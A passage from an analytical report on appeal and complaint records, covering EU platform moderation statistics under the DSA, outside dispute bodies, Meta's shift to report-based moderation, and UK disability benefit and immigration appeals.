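| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7% | 11.8% | 0.08% |

YouTube's users complained almost four times as often as TikTok's, but their complaints succeeded about a fifth as often, so the two platforms reversed a similar share of their actions. This is roughly what Shavell's model predicts if complaining is easier on YouTube, because more people with weak cases complain when it is easy. Snapchat doesn't fit the model's prediction, because its users rarely complained and rarely won.

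The last column also serves as the lower limit on errors described in the previous section. The upper limit for TikTok is about 97%.

Totals across all kinds of platform are harder to interpret. Maynard calculates that the very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome. That average includes the online shop SHEIN at 93.5% and Google Shopping at 90.3%, where sellers may win because they supply missing documents. It also excludes Google Search, which reported more complaints than any other service (17.8 million) but no outcomes.

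### Why the rates are rough

Platforms also have to file a statement of reasons in a public EU database each time they restrict someone's content. The database and the reports should therefore show about the same number of actions, but Trujillo and colleagues found large gaps. TikTok reported 259 million own-initiative actions but filed 169 million statements, and Snapchat reported 19.8 million but filed 0.69 million. Dividing by the database figures instead raises TikTok's request rate from 6% to 9% and Snapchat's from 0.7% to 19%. YouTube filed so few statements about ordinary videos and comments that the same calculation gives 41 complaints per action.

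Trujillo and colleagues could not establish which source is more accurate, or how many actions are missing from both. The table uses the reports because the request rates they produce are at least possible.

YouTube's 23% request rate may be too high. It excludes another 48 million actions that YouTube reported against advertisements, but the complaint total may include advertisers' complaints. If so, the request rate is 9%, and YouTube reversed only 0.9% of its actions.

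Complaints and actions do not match exactly on any platform. Complaints can be about flagged posts that a platform left up, which the table's denominator does not include, and some are about decisions made before July.

The reports don't separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about staff decisions. TikTok comes closest to a test of automated decisions, because it recorded 91% of its actions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram recorded none of theirs that way, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X recorded almost no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X took nearly all its actions on the day the content was posted.

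TikTok has continued to automate moderation. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's (2026) report on the company's August update. The decisions that TikTok reverses, 46% of those users contest, were therefore mostly made by software.

### A first estimate of what appeals repair

The DSA reports also contain a possible error rate that doesn't come from appeals. Platforms have to state the precision of their automated systems, meaning the share of automated actions that were correct. TikTok reported 97.6%, so about 2.4% of these actions were wrong, or 6.2 million if the figure holds for all 258.7 million actions.

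| Platform | Reported precision | Implied wrong actions | Reversals | Implied share put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 94% | 1.2 million | 0.015 million | 1.3% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 86% | 4.1 million | 0.67 million | 16% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 96% and 97% | 8.6 million | 5.5 million | 64% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 6.2 million | 7.1 million | 115% |

TikTok's reversals equal 115% of the mistakes implied by the precision it reported for its software. Both figures can be right only if at least 13% of the reversals did not correct an error among the software's actions. Some may have been made out of goodwill or because of new evidence, and others may have concerned rejected flags or earlier decisions. Otherwise, the software was less precise than TikTok reported.

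Meta's 64% is possible, but it depends heavily on the error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at "more than 90%" on Facebook and "more than 87%" on Instagram. If the error rates were 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram, appeals would have corrected only about 22% of the wrongful actions in the EU. The worldwide figures cover removed content, whereas the EU figures cover automated systems, so both can be correct. The share of Meta's mistakes that go uncorrected could therefore be anywhere from about a third to more than three-quarters.

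Even if Snapchat's true number of mistakes were a tenth of the number in the table, appeals would have corrected only 13% of them.

### People the complaint figures miss

All these calculations count a suspended account and a slightly less visible video as one action each, but platforms differ in which actions they use most. According to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports, YouTube removed content in 89% of its decisions. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X mostly suspended users, while TikTok and Pinterest mostly made posts less visible.

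The DSA requires platforms to notify users when they reduce a post's visibility, as well as when they remove it. But a user can easily overlook a notice about a post that remains in its usual place, and a platform that fails to send one leaves little evidence of the failure. On Pinterest, Trujillo and colleagues found a median gap of 372 days between the creation of the content and the platform's action, by which time the author may have forgotten the post.

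Users who give up on a platform after a mistaken removal do not appear in the complaint figures either. Surveys can reach some of them.

Platforms also stop some people from complaining. Under Article 23 of the DSA, a platform must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Maynard counts 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1,516,915 of them by YouTube. Platforms suspended only 438 people or organisations for unfounded flags.

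YouTube's number is very high for a penalty aimed at frequent complainers, at about one suspension for every 4.6 complaints the platform received. Either YouTube applied the penalty after very few complaints, or it counted something broader than the law describes. If the count is right, it helps explain why appeal records can look stable while more people lose access to appeals. A user who has made nine unfounded complaints may be right about the tenth, but nobody will review it until the suspension ends.

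### Whether a person answers

Article 20 of the DSA bans solely automated decisions on complaints and requires supervision by "appropriately qualified staff". A platform can still use a model to sort and summarise complaints and recommend an answer for a member of staff to approve. Complaint totals do not show how much of the case that person looks at.

TikTok had enough human moderators to glance at every complaint, but they could hardly have investigated each one. The company had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in late 2025, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Its 15.4 million complaints come to roughly 32 per moderator per working day. Reviewing those would take about half an hour at one minute each, but more than five hours at ten minutes each, leaving little time for the rest of the job.

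Language further limits who can review a post. The Danish centre found that none of the eight platforms had moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram shared 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators but only three Estonian speakers, two Latvian speakers and one Maltese speaker. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators, so a reviewer there would need translation software to read a Danish joke that a model had misread.

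Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* lists the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts among the high-impact decisions that people still make. Meta also assures users that they can appeal against action on their posts, but does not similarly promise that a person will decide those appeals. Elsewhere, the company has announced that newer language models will need "less human review" in areas that it can easily automate.

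A human reviewer can also lack the facts that would change the decision. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not given users a lawful way to challenge moderation decisions, because they could not add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. On such a platform, a bicycle seller, for example, could not send in her receipts, so the reviewer would see much the same case as the software. Appeals then lose their main advantage over more accurate software, which is that users can supply evidence the software did not have.

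### What outside reviewers found

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their decisions are not binding, but platforms have to engage with the bodies in good faith.

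Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could accept about 12,400 of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made 10,285 decisions and had seen the disputed content in 2,907 of them, or 28%. In the other 7,378, the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days, so the centre found for the user by default.

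| Type of dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

In the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's analysis, dispute bodies decided against platforms in 85.5% of 7,770 cases, more than twice the rate at which platforms reversed their own decisions. Maynard asks whether stronger cases reach the outside bodies or whether platforms judge themselves too leniently. Both may be true, but default decisions probably explain the high rate. If Appeals Centre Europe counted its default decisions as losses for the platform, its rate would rise from 59% to 88% with no additional posts reviewed.

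Even the 59% cannot serve as an error rate, because users selected these cases twice. They first chose to contest a decision, and then cared and knew enough to take the dispute outside the platform. Maynard found one outside dispute for roughly every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The people who go that far may have unusually strong cases or be unusually persistent.

Campaigning organisations also affect which disputes reach the centre. Three of them brought around half of the disputes about posts left up in which the centre saw the content, more than 1,000 cases. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of these. One organisation, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. This is good evidence that the filters miss hate speech in Slovak. But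 because such organisations look for clear violations, their success rates are a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong when they reject an ordinary user's flag.

Platforms then influence which of the remaining cases an outsider can examine. An outside reviewer usually depends on the platform to see a removed post, and platforms supplied the content in only about a third of the removal cases that the centre decided. The centre could examine about two-thirds of the posts left up, partly because it can open a public link itself if the platform does not reply. Outsiders therefore have the most difficulty helping people whose posts were removed, who also have the most obvious reason to appeal.

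#### Account suspensions

This problem is worst for people who have lost a whole account. The centre began accepting these disputes in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests and accepted more than 5,000, of which over 4,600 were about Facebook and Instagram. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of those 4,600, about 2%.

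The centre asks the platform for the last item that led to the suspension. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find it, or sent only the user's short profile biography. The centre then issued a default decision in the user's favour, which the platform can ignore. The centre reports hearing every week from users frustrated by this outcome, many of them presumably still without their accounts.

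The centre upheld most of the suspensions it could examine, but this doesn't show that most suspensions are justified. If platforms can more easily find the content in well-documented cases, the 35% overturn rate will be too low an estimate for all suspensions. A platform could also choose to send only the files that support its decision, though the report doesn't establish that any did.

Some suspended users cannot use this route. The centre does not handle disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a person whom software has wrongly linked to such material has to go elsewhere. Hungary's dispute body rejected cases in which a platform had suspended a hacked account, because the body could not identify a decision that the user could challenge. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation, first considered disabled accounts in the second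 half of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

#### Winning without getting the post back

A dispute body's decision in the user's favor does not by itself correct the platform's mistake. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five dispute bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, the Berlin-based User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. But their figures on what happened after the decisions are unfavorable to the system.

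User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but this figure includes many cases decided without the evidence. Among cases where it needed the restricted content for its review, it had to decide 66% with information missing, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favor.

At TikTok, users got what they wanted in 69% of cases, because the platform either reversed its own decision early or carried out a decision in their favour. The figure was 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data of this kind. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from the three campaigning organisations, and knows of only a handful that were carried out.

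The total number of decisions in users' favour is therefore a bad measure of what the outside bodies repair. But in hundreds of removal cases where an outsider could see the post, the outsider disagreed with the platform about half the time. Even among strongly selected cases, that is too often to assume, as the previous section's upper limit on errors does, that the platform's internal review was right whenever it rejected an appeal.

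### What flags catch

The DSA requires platforms to let anyone report content they think is illegal, and EU users report more than 400,000 items a month to the eight platforms in the Danish study.

Software still starts far more actions than these reports do. In the second half of 2025, Facebook reported about 155,000 actions after users' reports of illegal content and 172 million on its own initiative. YouTube reported about 419,000 and 30 million. Reports of illegal content are only some of users' flags, and many others allege only a breach of the platform's rules.

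Platforms vary widely in how often they act on flags. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculated the number of moderation actions per 100 reported items. X took 64, YouTube 53, Instagram 19, Pinterest 17 and Facebook 9. Facebook's low figure could mean that its users report many lawful posts they merely dislike, or that it dismisses good reports, and the ratio alone can't show which.

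Careless reports are less likely to come from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators recognise as experts in illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first. If careless users were the whole explanation, Facebook should act on trusted flaggers' reports much more often than on other reports. It took only 3 actions for every 100 items they reported, compared with 62 on TikTok and 96 on Pinterest.

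But a single report can list many items, which can make this comparison misleading. Trusted flaggers sent Facebook about 366 reports a month, or 2,200 in the half-year, and Facebook reported 1,116 actions in response. That is 3 actions per 100 items but about 51 per 100 reports. If a flagger lists dozens of copies of a scam advertisement and Facebook counts the removal of the advertiser's account as one action, the ratio of actions to items will be low even though the report fully succeeded. Many of the reports to Facebook do concern scams, so the low ratio may exaggerate how often the company does nothing.

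In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a Champions League football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of these disputes by the time of its report and disagreed with Meta in all 20. Several of the comments remained on Instagram despite the formal disputes.

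Figures for removals before anyone complained can make a platform's detection look more complete than it is. Meta reports that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before a user reported them. Both figures cover only the advertisements that Meta removed and exclude any that neither the software nor a user caught, so a platform that missed half of all scams could publish the same percentage.

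### Meta's decision to wait for reports

In January 2025 Meta began relying more on user reports. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting. Kaplan estimated that one to two in ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta also relaxed several of its rules, including those on hate speech.

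Meta moved a large class of posts from automated decisions to review on request. It expected to wrongly remove fewer posts and accepted a risk of wrongly leaving more up. Its later reports include a measure of each error. For removals, the company first published changes in the number of mistakes, and later precision. For posts left up, it labels a sample of views, a form of random-sample review, to estimate "prevalence", the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules.

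| Period | Mistaken removals, according to Meta | Main changes in prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Down by half in the US | Violent content, bullying and harassment up on Facebook |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the US since the effort began | Violent content up on Facebook |
| Third quarter of 2025 | About one removal in ten, worldwide | Nudity and violent content up on both platforms; bullying and harassment up on Facebook |
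| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Similar, except that a bug briefly more than doubled them | Violent content down on Facebook, to 0.15–0.16% of views |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | Violent content up to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram; nudity down on Facebook |

The first row comes from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the second from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and the last from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

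Much of the fall of more than 75% in mistakes may have come from removing fewer posts rather than from greater accuracy. Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, of which 150 were mistakes, the middle of Kaplan's estimate. A 75% cut leaves about 38 mistakes. If one removal in ten is still wrong, Meta now removes about 380 posts. Removals have fallen by 62%, while the share that are mistakes has fallen from 15% to 10%. This example mixes American and worldwide figures, so it shows only how the two claims can both be true.

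Evidence from the EU is similar. The Danish centre cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 and attributed the cut to the January changes. The cut benefits people whose lawful posts would previously have been removed.

Meta says the prevalence of harmful content stayed about the same in most areas after the change, and its figures do not show a general surge. The exceptions are hard to attribute to the change. Violent content on Facebook fell in late 2025, which Meta attributes to adjustments in its detection technology, and then rose again by about a third. Meta attributes that rise, and an increase of about half on Instagram, to world events. It credits large language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook.

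Prevalence doesn't depend on flags, but it still has weaknesses as a test of this policy. Meta measures it against its current rules, so when the company permits a kind of insult it used to forbid, views of that insult stop counting, and prevalence can fall even as users see more of those insults. Changes in how content is labelled also affect the figure. Meta attributed increases in several categories in late 2025 largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures. In March 2026 it announced that AI tools would help to measure prevalence in its next reports, so comparisons with earlier reports may partly reflect the change in labelling.

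An average over views also gives little weight to harm that falls on a few people. A threat that only its target and a dozen classmates see adds 13 views to a total in the billions. If waiting for reports mainly leaves such posts up, prevalence could stay flat while the people affected are much worse off.

In the second half of 2025, Meta reported that its moderation software in the EU had a recall of 52% on Facebook and 73% on Instagram. If recall has its usual meaning, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches, then nearly half of such posts on Facebook would have come down only if someone flagged them. But platforms seem to calculate recall very differently. YouTube reported 0.15% for ordinary content and 99.96% for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether such figures are comparable.

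Unlike flags alone, Meta's sampling could show outsiders whether users are finding the posts that software used to find, if Meta kept its rules and labels fixed and published prevalence separately for the violations on which it now waits for reports. Meta instead publishes prevalence by policy area, and a single area can contain both severe violations that the software still looks for and milder ones that Meta leaves to users to report.

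## Appeal records in welfare and immigration

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) follows decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main benefit for disabled adults in England and Wales, from start to finish. The totals of actions and complaints that online platforms publish do not follow any one group of decisions this way. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports what had happened by March 2026 to the decisions the department made between January 2021 and December 2025.

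People make these decisions. A health professional assesses the claimant, and a DWP case manager decides whether to pay and how much. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI system would be wrong. They are better evidence of how many people persist through an appeals process and what a second and third reviewer conclude about the same case.

A claimant who disagrees with a decision must ask DWP to look at it again before appealing to an independent tribunal. DWP calls this first step "mandatory reconsideration", but it is a form of review on request because it happens only if the claimant asks. Both steps are free, and the normal time limit for each is one month.

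### Five years of disability decisions

The table covers initial decisions, which are about new claims and people moving from an older benefit, and award reviews, which are about people who already receive PIP. DWP publishes the first two rows and the percentages for each stage. Multiplying these gives the other numbers, which are rounded to the nearest 10,000.

| Stage | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
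|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Reconsiderations requested | 710,000 (20%) | 300,000 (12%) |
| Changed on reconsideration | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Appeals lodged | 240,000 (7%) | 110,000 (4%) |
| Changed by DWP before the hearing | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Overturned at a hearing | 110,000 (3%) | 30,000 (1%) |
| Changed at any stage | 270,000 (7%) | 160,000 (6%) |

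The last row is approximate because it counts claimants twice if they won a little on reconsideration and more at the tribunal, and it does not yet include people waiting for an answer.

The 20% in the second row differs from the request rate defined earlier because 54% of the initial decisions were awards. Some people with awards also ask for a reconsideration, usually because they think they should get a higher award. About 1.66 million people got no award. Even if all 710,000 requests had come from them, the request rate would be 43%, and about 950,000 people would not have asked for a reconsideration.

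That ceiling is still far above the 6% of TikTok's actions that users contested. PIP can be worth several thousand pounds a year, so the difference fits Shavell's prediction that people appeal more when more is at stake.

### Where people drop out

Reconsideration left about 600,000 initial decisions unchanged, and only 240,000 appeals followed. At least 360,000 people, or six in ten, stopped after disputing the decision once. Some must have accepted DWP's explanation. Others may have dreaded a hearing or been too ill to continue, but the statistics do not record reasons. If these people had appealed and won only half as often as those who had a hearing, tribunals would have overturned about 120,000 more decisions, which is more than the total they did overturn.

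Of the 270,000 changed decisions, about 110,000 changed at reconsideration, and the other 160,000 or so changed only after the claimant had asked a second time. An organisation that offered only internal review would have recorded a reversal rate of 16% and might have concluded that its first decisions were sound.

Pursuing a claim through to appeal also takes time. In April 2026 a typical new claim took 18 weeks and a typical reconsideration took six. Benefit appeals were on average 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), so a claimant who wins at a hearing may have waited more than a year since applying.

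The queues for benefit appeals and reconsiderations are growing. Tribunals received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000. By October, 71,000 reconsiderations were outstanding for PIP and 88,500 for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

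Appeals can surge because an agency is deciding more cases, even if its decisions are no worse. DWP cleared 42% more PIP reconsiderations in the three months to April 2026 than a year before, and every claimant who loses at that stage gains the right to appeal. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes the same effect in asylum, where the Home Office worked through its backlog faster and so issued more refusals that could be appealed. DWP also became less generous over the same year, as the share of assessed new claims that led to an award fell from 50% to 44%.

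#### Claims that end before an assessment

The table leaves out people who never reached an assessment. About 640,000 of the 4 million new claims that DWP cleared in the five years to April 2026 ended without one because the claimant withdrew, missed the appointment or was turned down earlier, often for not returning a form. DWP calls this last kind of refusal an "automatic disallowance". Of all PIP decisions, it is the most like one made by fixed rules, whether or not software applies them.

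These decisions seem to be changed often when someone challenges them. Across all 1.4 million reconsiderations in those five years, 28% led to a change. Subtracting the two groups in the table leaves about 400,000, mostly of decisions made without an assessment, and roughly half of those led to a change. This is a rough estimate because the periods don't match exactly. But a high rate makes sense for a rule about late forms, since a missing form doesn't show whether the claimant was in hospital. Any automated system that treats a lack of response as a reason to refuse would have the same weakness.

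### Does a high success rate mean that most refusals are wrong?

Tribunals overturned 65% of the initial PIP decisions they ruled on at a hearing. Trussell (2026), a charity that supports food banks, cites this figure as evidence that assessment decisions are "too often wrong". That conclusion is fair if 270,000 changed decisions in five years is too many. But the figure doesn't show that most refusals are wrong, because it covers only decisions that reached a hearing.

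Even if all 270,000 changes had gone to people refused outright, DWP and the tribunals would have changed only 16% of refusals. For most refusals to be wrong, at least 40% of those left unchanged would also have to be wrong. That is possible, but the appeal record can't establish it. DWP's figure of 3% overturned at a hearing doesn't show that the other 97% of decisions were right either, since most claimants never challenged theirs.

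Claimants who get a hearing are very unusual. Only about one in twenty initial decisions reached a hearing, and by then the claimant had disagreed with DWP twice and waited for months. Claimants have more reason to persist if their case is strong or an adviser tells them they will probably win.

New evidence also raises the success rate. In 2019 DWP began to contact claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Reviewers probably learned things the original case managers had not known, since the first decisions are unlikely to have become so much worse in eleven months. Many of the reversed decisions would not count as errors under the test Agarwal and colleagues proposed for platforms, because the reviewer had different evidence.

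Reviewers can also disagree about the same evidence. PIP assessors give points for how well a person manages activities such as cooking and washing, and a claimant needs eight points for the lower rate of the daily living part. One assessor may think a woman with arthritis can cook with a special peeler, and another that she needs someone to help her. Tribunal panels usually include a doctor and a member with experience of disability, question the claimant directly and make their own decision. If they tend to award slightly more points than DWP's assessors, they will overturn many borderline refusals that a different panel might have upheld.

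The think tank Policy Exchange focused on the tribunals, arguing in December 2025 that the appeals process itself needs fundamental reform. Its report was reposted in Professional Interpreters Alliance's *An Assessment of the Benefit Appeals System* (2025). A high overturn rate could result from mistaken refusals or over-generous tribunals. To tell which, several reviewers would have to judge the same files without knowing the earlier results.

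### Why a persistently high rate still points to a fault

Claimants' choices about whether to appeal explain why strong cases reach the tribunal, but not why DWP defends them. After someone appeals, DWP can change the decision without a hearing. It did so in 19% of appeals against initial decisions and 45% of appeals against award reviews. If DWP were good at recognising cases it would lose, it would concede those and win a good share of the hearings. Even after these concessions, it lost 65% of hearings about initial decisions and 80% of those about award reviews.

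DWP could fairly argue that it can't always predict what a claimant will tell the panel. But if a few questions at a hearing regularly bring out facts that change the result, an assessor could have asked those questions a year earlier. The fault would then lie in how the department gathers evidence rather than how it weighs it, and the claimant would have gone without the money either way.

The award reviews are especially hard to excuse because DWP already had a file on each of these people and had previously decided that they qualified. When they appealed, DWP conceded almost half the cases before a judge ruled, although it had reconsidered each decision only months earlier. Some of these claimants may have sent in new medical letters, but with so many concessions, DWP's reconsiderations probably aren't very thorough.

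A high reversal rate among decisions an organisation chose to defend is a good reason to investigate, whether staff or software made the decisions, but it doesn't give the error rate.

### Immigration refusals

Benefit claimants can appeal against almost any refusal, but many people refused by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, cannot. Since the Immigration Act 2014, the right of appeal has mainly covered refusals of asylum and human rights claims, the loss of refugee protection or citizenship, and decisions under free movement law and the schemes that replaced it. A student or skilled worker whose application fails can usually ask only for an administrative review, in which another Home Office official checks for mistakes. Someone refused an ordinary visitor visa normally has neither option and would have to ask a court for judicial review.

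In 2025 an administrative review cost £80. An appeal cost £80 if the judge decided it on paper and £140 with a hearing, although some people were exempt. The usual deadline for both was 14 days for people in the UK and 28 days for people abroad. The 14-day deadline is about half the month allowed for PIP, and some people have to find a lawyer in a second language in that time.

Caseworkers decide most of these applications, with some help from software. The Home Office has used a tool to sort visa applications by risk. The EU Settlement Scheme, for EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit, automatically checks tax and benefit records for proof of residence.

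*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that judges allowed 38% of the immigration appeals they decided between April and June 2026. They allowed 39% of asylum and protection appeals, 42% of human rights appeals and 26% of appeals about European free movement. But judges decided fewer than half of the 17,000 cases the tribunal closed.

| How the appeal ended | Share of closed cases | Approximate number |
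|---|---|---|
| Judge allowed it | 17% | 2,900 |
| Judge dismissed it | 28% | 4,700 |
| Withdrawn | 29% | 4,900 |
| Struck out for an unpaid fee | 17% | 2,900 |
| Invalid or too late | 9% | 1,500 |

In three months, the tribunal struck out 2,900 appeals for an unpaid fee, about as many as its judges allowed. The share struck out for this reason was 9% a year earlier. In Shavell's model, a fee improves an appeals system by deterring people with weak cases, but nobody examined these cases, so nobody knows how many were weak. If judges would have allowed them at the same rate as the appeals they decided, about 1,100 people lost appeals they would have won.

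The withdrawn appeals are ambiguous too. They can include people who gave up as well as people whose refusal the Home Office withdrew, and only the withdrawn refusals suggest an error. The Home Office reviews some of its refusals before an appeal reaches a judge, and the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration called for evidence on that process in 2026.

These figures count cases closed in one quarter, so they do not show what share of decisions were appealed or track the same group of cases over time, as DWP's figures do. The average asylum appeal had taken 72 weeks. At the end of June the tribunal had 156,000 open cases, more than two years' work at its current pace.

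Because of such delays, the outcome of an appeal may not show whether the original decision was right. Asylum judges consider the danger at the time of the hearing, and it may have changed since the refusal. *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026*, from the immigration law information service EIN, reports that the Home Office's grant rate for Syrians fell from 98% to 10%. A Syrian whom a caseworker wrongly refused just before that change might now lose an appeal, and the refusal would count as correct in the statistics. Someone else could win an appeal against a refusal that was reasonable at the time because war has since broken out in their country.

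#### The EU Settlement Scheme

By the end of November 2021, the Home Office had concluded more than 5.9 million applications to the EU Settlement Scheme and granted status in more than 5.5 million of them, according to its *Response to the ICIBI's report on the EU Settlement Scheme* (2022). Roughly 400,000 applications, or 7%, ended without status because they were refused, withdrawn or invalid.

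As with PIP, a favourable decision could still be partly wrong. The scheme grants either permanent "settled" status or temporary "pre-settled" status, and a person entitled to settled status might receive only pre-settled status because some of her years in the UK had left no tax record. Her case would count among the 5.5 million grants, and because she had been approved, she might not realise for years that she had anything to challenge.

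Settlement Scheme applicants could choose between an administrative review and an appeal until October 2023, when the Home Office ended administrative review for new decisions. Challenges to those decisions now go to the tribunal, where they probably make up most of the free movement category. That category accounts for 29% of new immigration appeals and has the lowest success rate of the three main types. The success rate may be lower because many of these cases depend on dates and documents, which leave a judge less room to disagree with the Home Office than an asylum seeker's account of persecution does.

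### What inspectors found inside administrative review

Administrative review is closer than a tribunal to what most companies offer, because the organisation that made the decision also reviews it. When Parliament debated the 2014 Act, members doubted that administrative review could replace an appeal. An amendment in the House of Lords led the Home Secretary to commission an inspection. ICIBI (2016) examined whether reviewers found errors, whether they corrected them, and whether they were independent of the original decision-makers.

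The inspector found significant room for improvement and made 14 recommendations. Staff at the border reviewed their colleagues' decisions locally. The inspector saw no sign of bias there, but found it harder to confirm that reviewers at the border and overseas were truly separate from the original decision-makers. EIN reported that Colin Yeo, an immigration barrister, called the reviews "a very poor replacement for appeals" and pointed to a much lower success rate.

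The success rate may have fallen because a Home Office official, rather than an independent judge, was now reviewing broadly the same kinds of refusal. But the grounds for review had also changed. The Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* explains that the new process concentrates on errors in applying the rules or assessing evidence. An applicant who would have won before a judge by bringing a missing bank statement could therefore lose an administrative review even if the reviewer made no mistake.

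To tell the two explanations apart, the Home Office would need to know how many of the refusals upheld on review were wrong. Its evaluation cites limited data on decision quality as one obstacle to judging the reform against its original aims.

According to ICIBI's report on a further inspection in 2019, *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*, reviews inside the UK had improved considerably by early 2017, but those at the border and overseas had improved more slowly. In June 2026 ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews* concluded that the system was still "a long way from working in the way that was intended", so the improvement evidently did not last or did not go far enough.

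After the 2019 inspection, the inspector also recommended quality checks on decisions that nobody challenges, using samples large enough to give at least 95% confidence. Where a decision depended on whether the applicant was believable, a manager was to check every one before it went out. The Home Office accepted this only in part, saying its policy was to sample at least 2% of decisions. A fixed percentage is an odd way to set a sample size, because the sample can be too small when there are few decisions. If a type of application has 50,000 decisions, 2% is 1,000 cases, which is plenty to estimate an error rate, but if it has 500, 2% is ten cases, and a reviewer who finds one mistake among them learns almost nothing about the other 490.

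### Whether agencies learn from reversals

A successful appeal could also help people who never appealed, if the agency found out what went wrong in the first decision and changed how it makes later ones. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a 2021 report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, called for better use of tribunal outcomes to improve benefit decisions.

Five years later, this still seems to be a weak point. In September 2026, the Timms Review (2026), an official review of PIP produced jointly with disabled people, again recommended stronger feedback from reconsiderations and appeals, so that both assessors and DWP's decision-makers learn from them. It also proposed a framework for how DWP and its contractors make, review and correct decisions. Other proposals, including an advocacy service for claimants who struggle to explain their needs, would help people who drop out.

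DWP's *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) announced the final report on 24 November. The government immediately accepted two recommendations: a fast-track route for people with severe, well-evidenced conditions, and fewer award reviews for people whose conditions are unlikely to improve. The second would prevent some of the mistaken reviews that claimants must now appeal. The government had not yet responded to the wider recommendations, and the announcement did not mention feedback from appeals.

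To learn from lost appeals, an agency needs to record why it lost each one. If a claimant won because she brought a new letter from her doctor, DWP might need to ask for such letters earlier. If she won because the case manager misread a rule, DWP needs to retrain the case manager. If the panel took a different view of how well she could cook, perhaps nothing needs to change. An agency that records all three as "overturned" can't tell which response is needed.

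Another problem at the Home Office is that the people who could learn from a reversal have often left. According to EIN's summary of an asylum casework inspection carried out from June to December 2025, 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%. They had typically stayed for about 11 months. The average asylum appeal takes more than 16 months, so many caseworkers will have left before a judge rules on even their first refusals.

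The inspector recommended that the Home Office build stronger systems for feedback and learning and restore quality as a main objective alongside productivity. The Home Office accepted both recommendations and has begun work on them. Unlike a caseworker who leaves after 11 months, an automated system could in principle apply the lesson of a tribunal ruling to every later case. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, however, the government kept raising unlawful debts for years after tribunals began rejecting them.

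## Who asks for review: surveys, tax records and experiments

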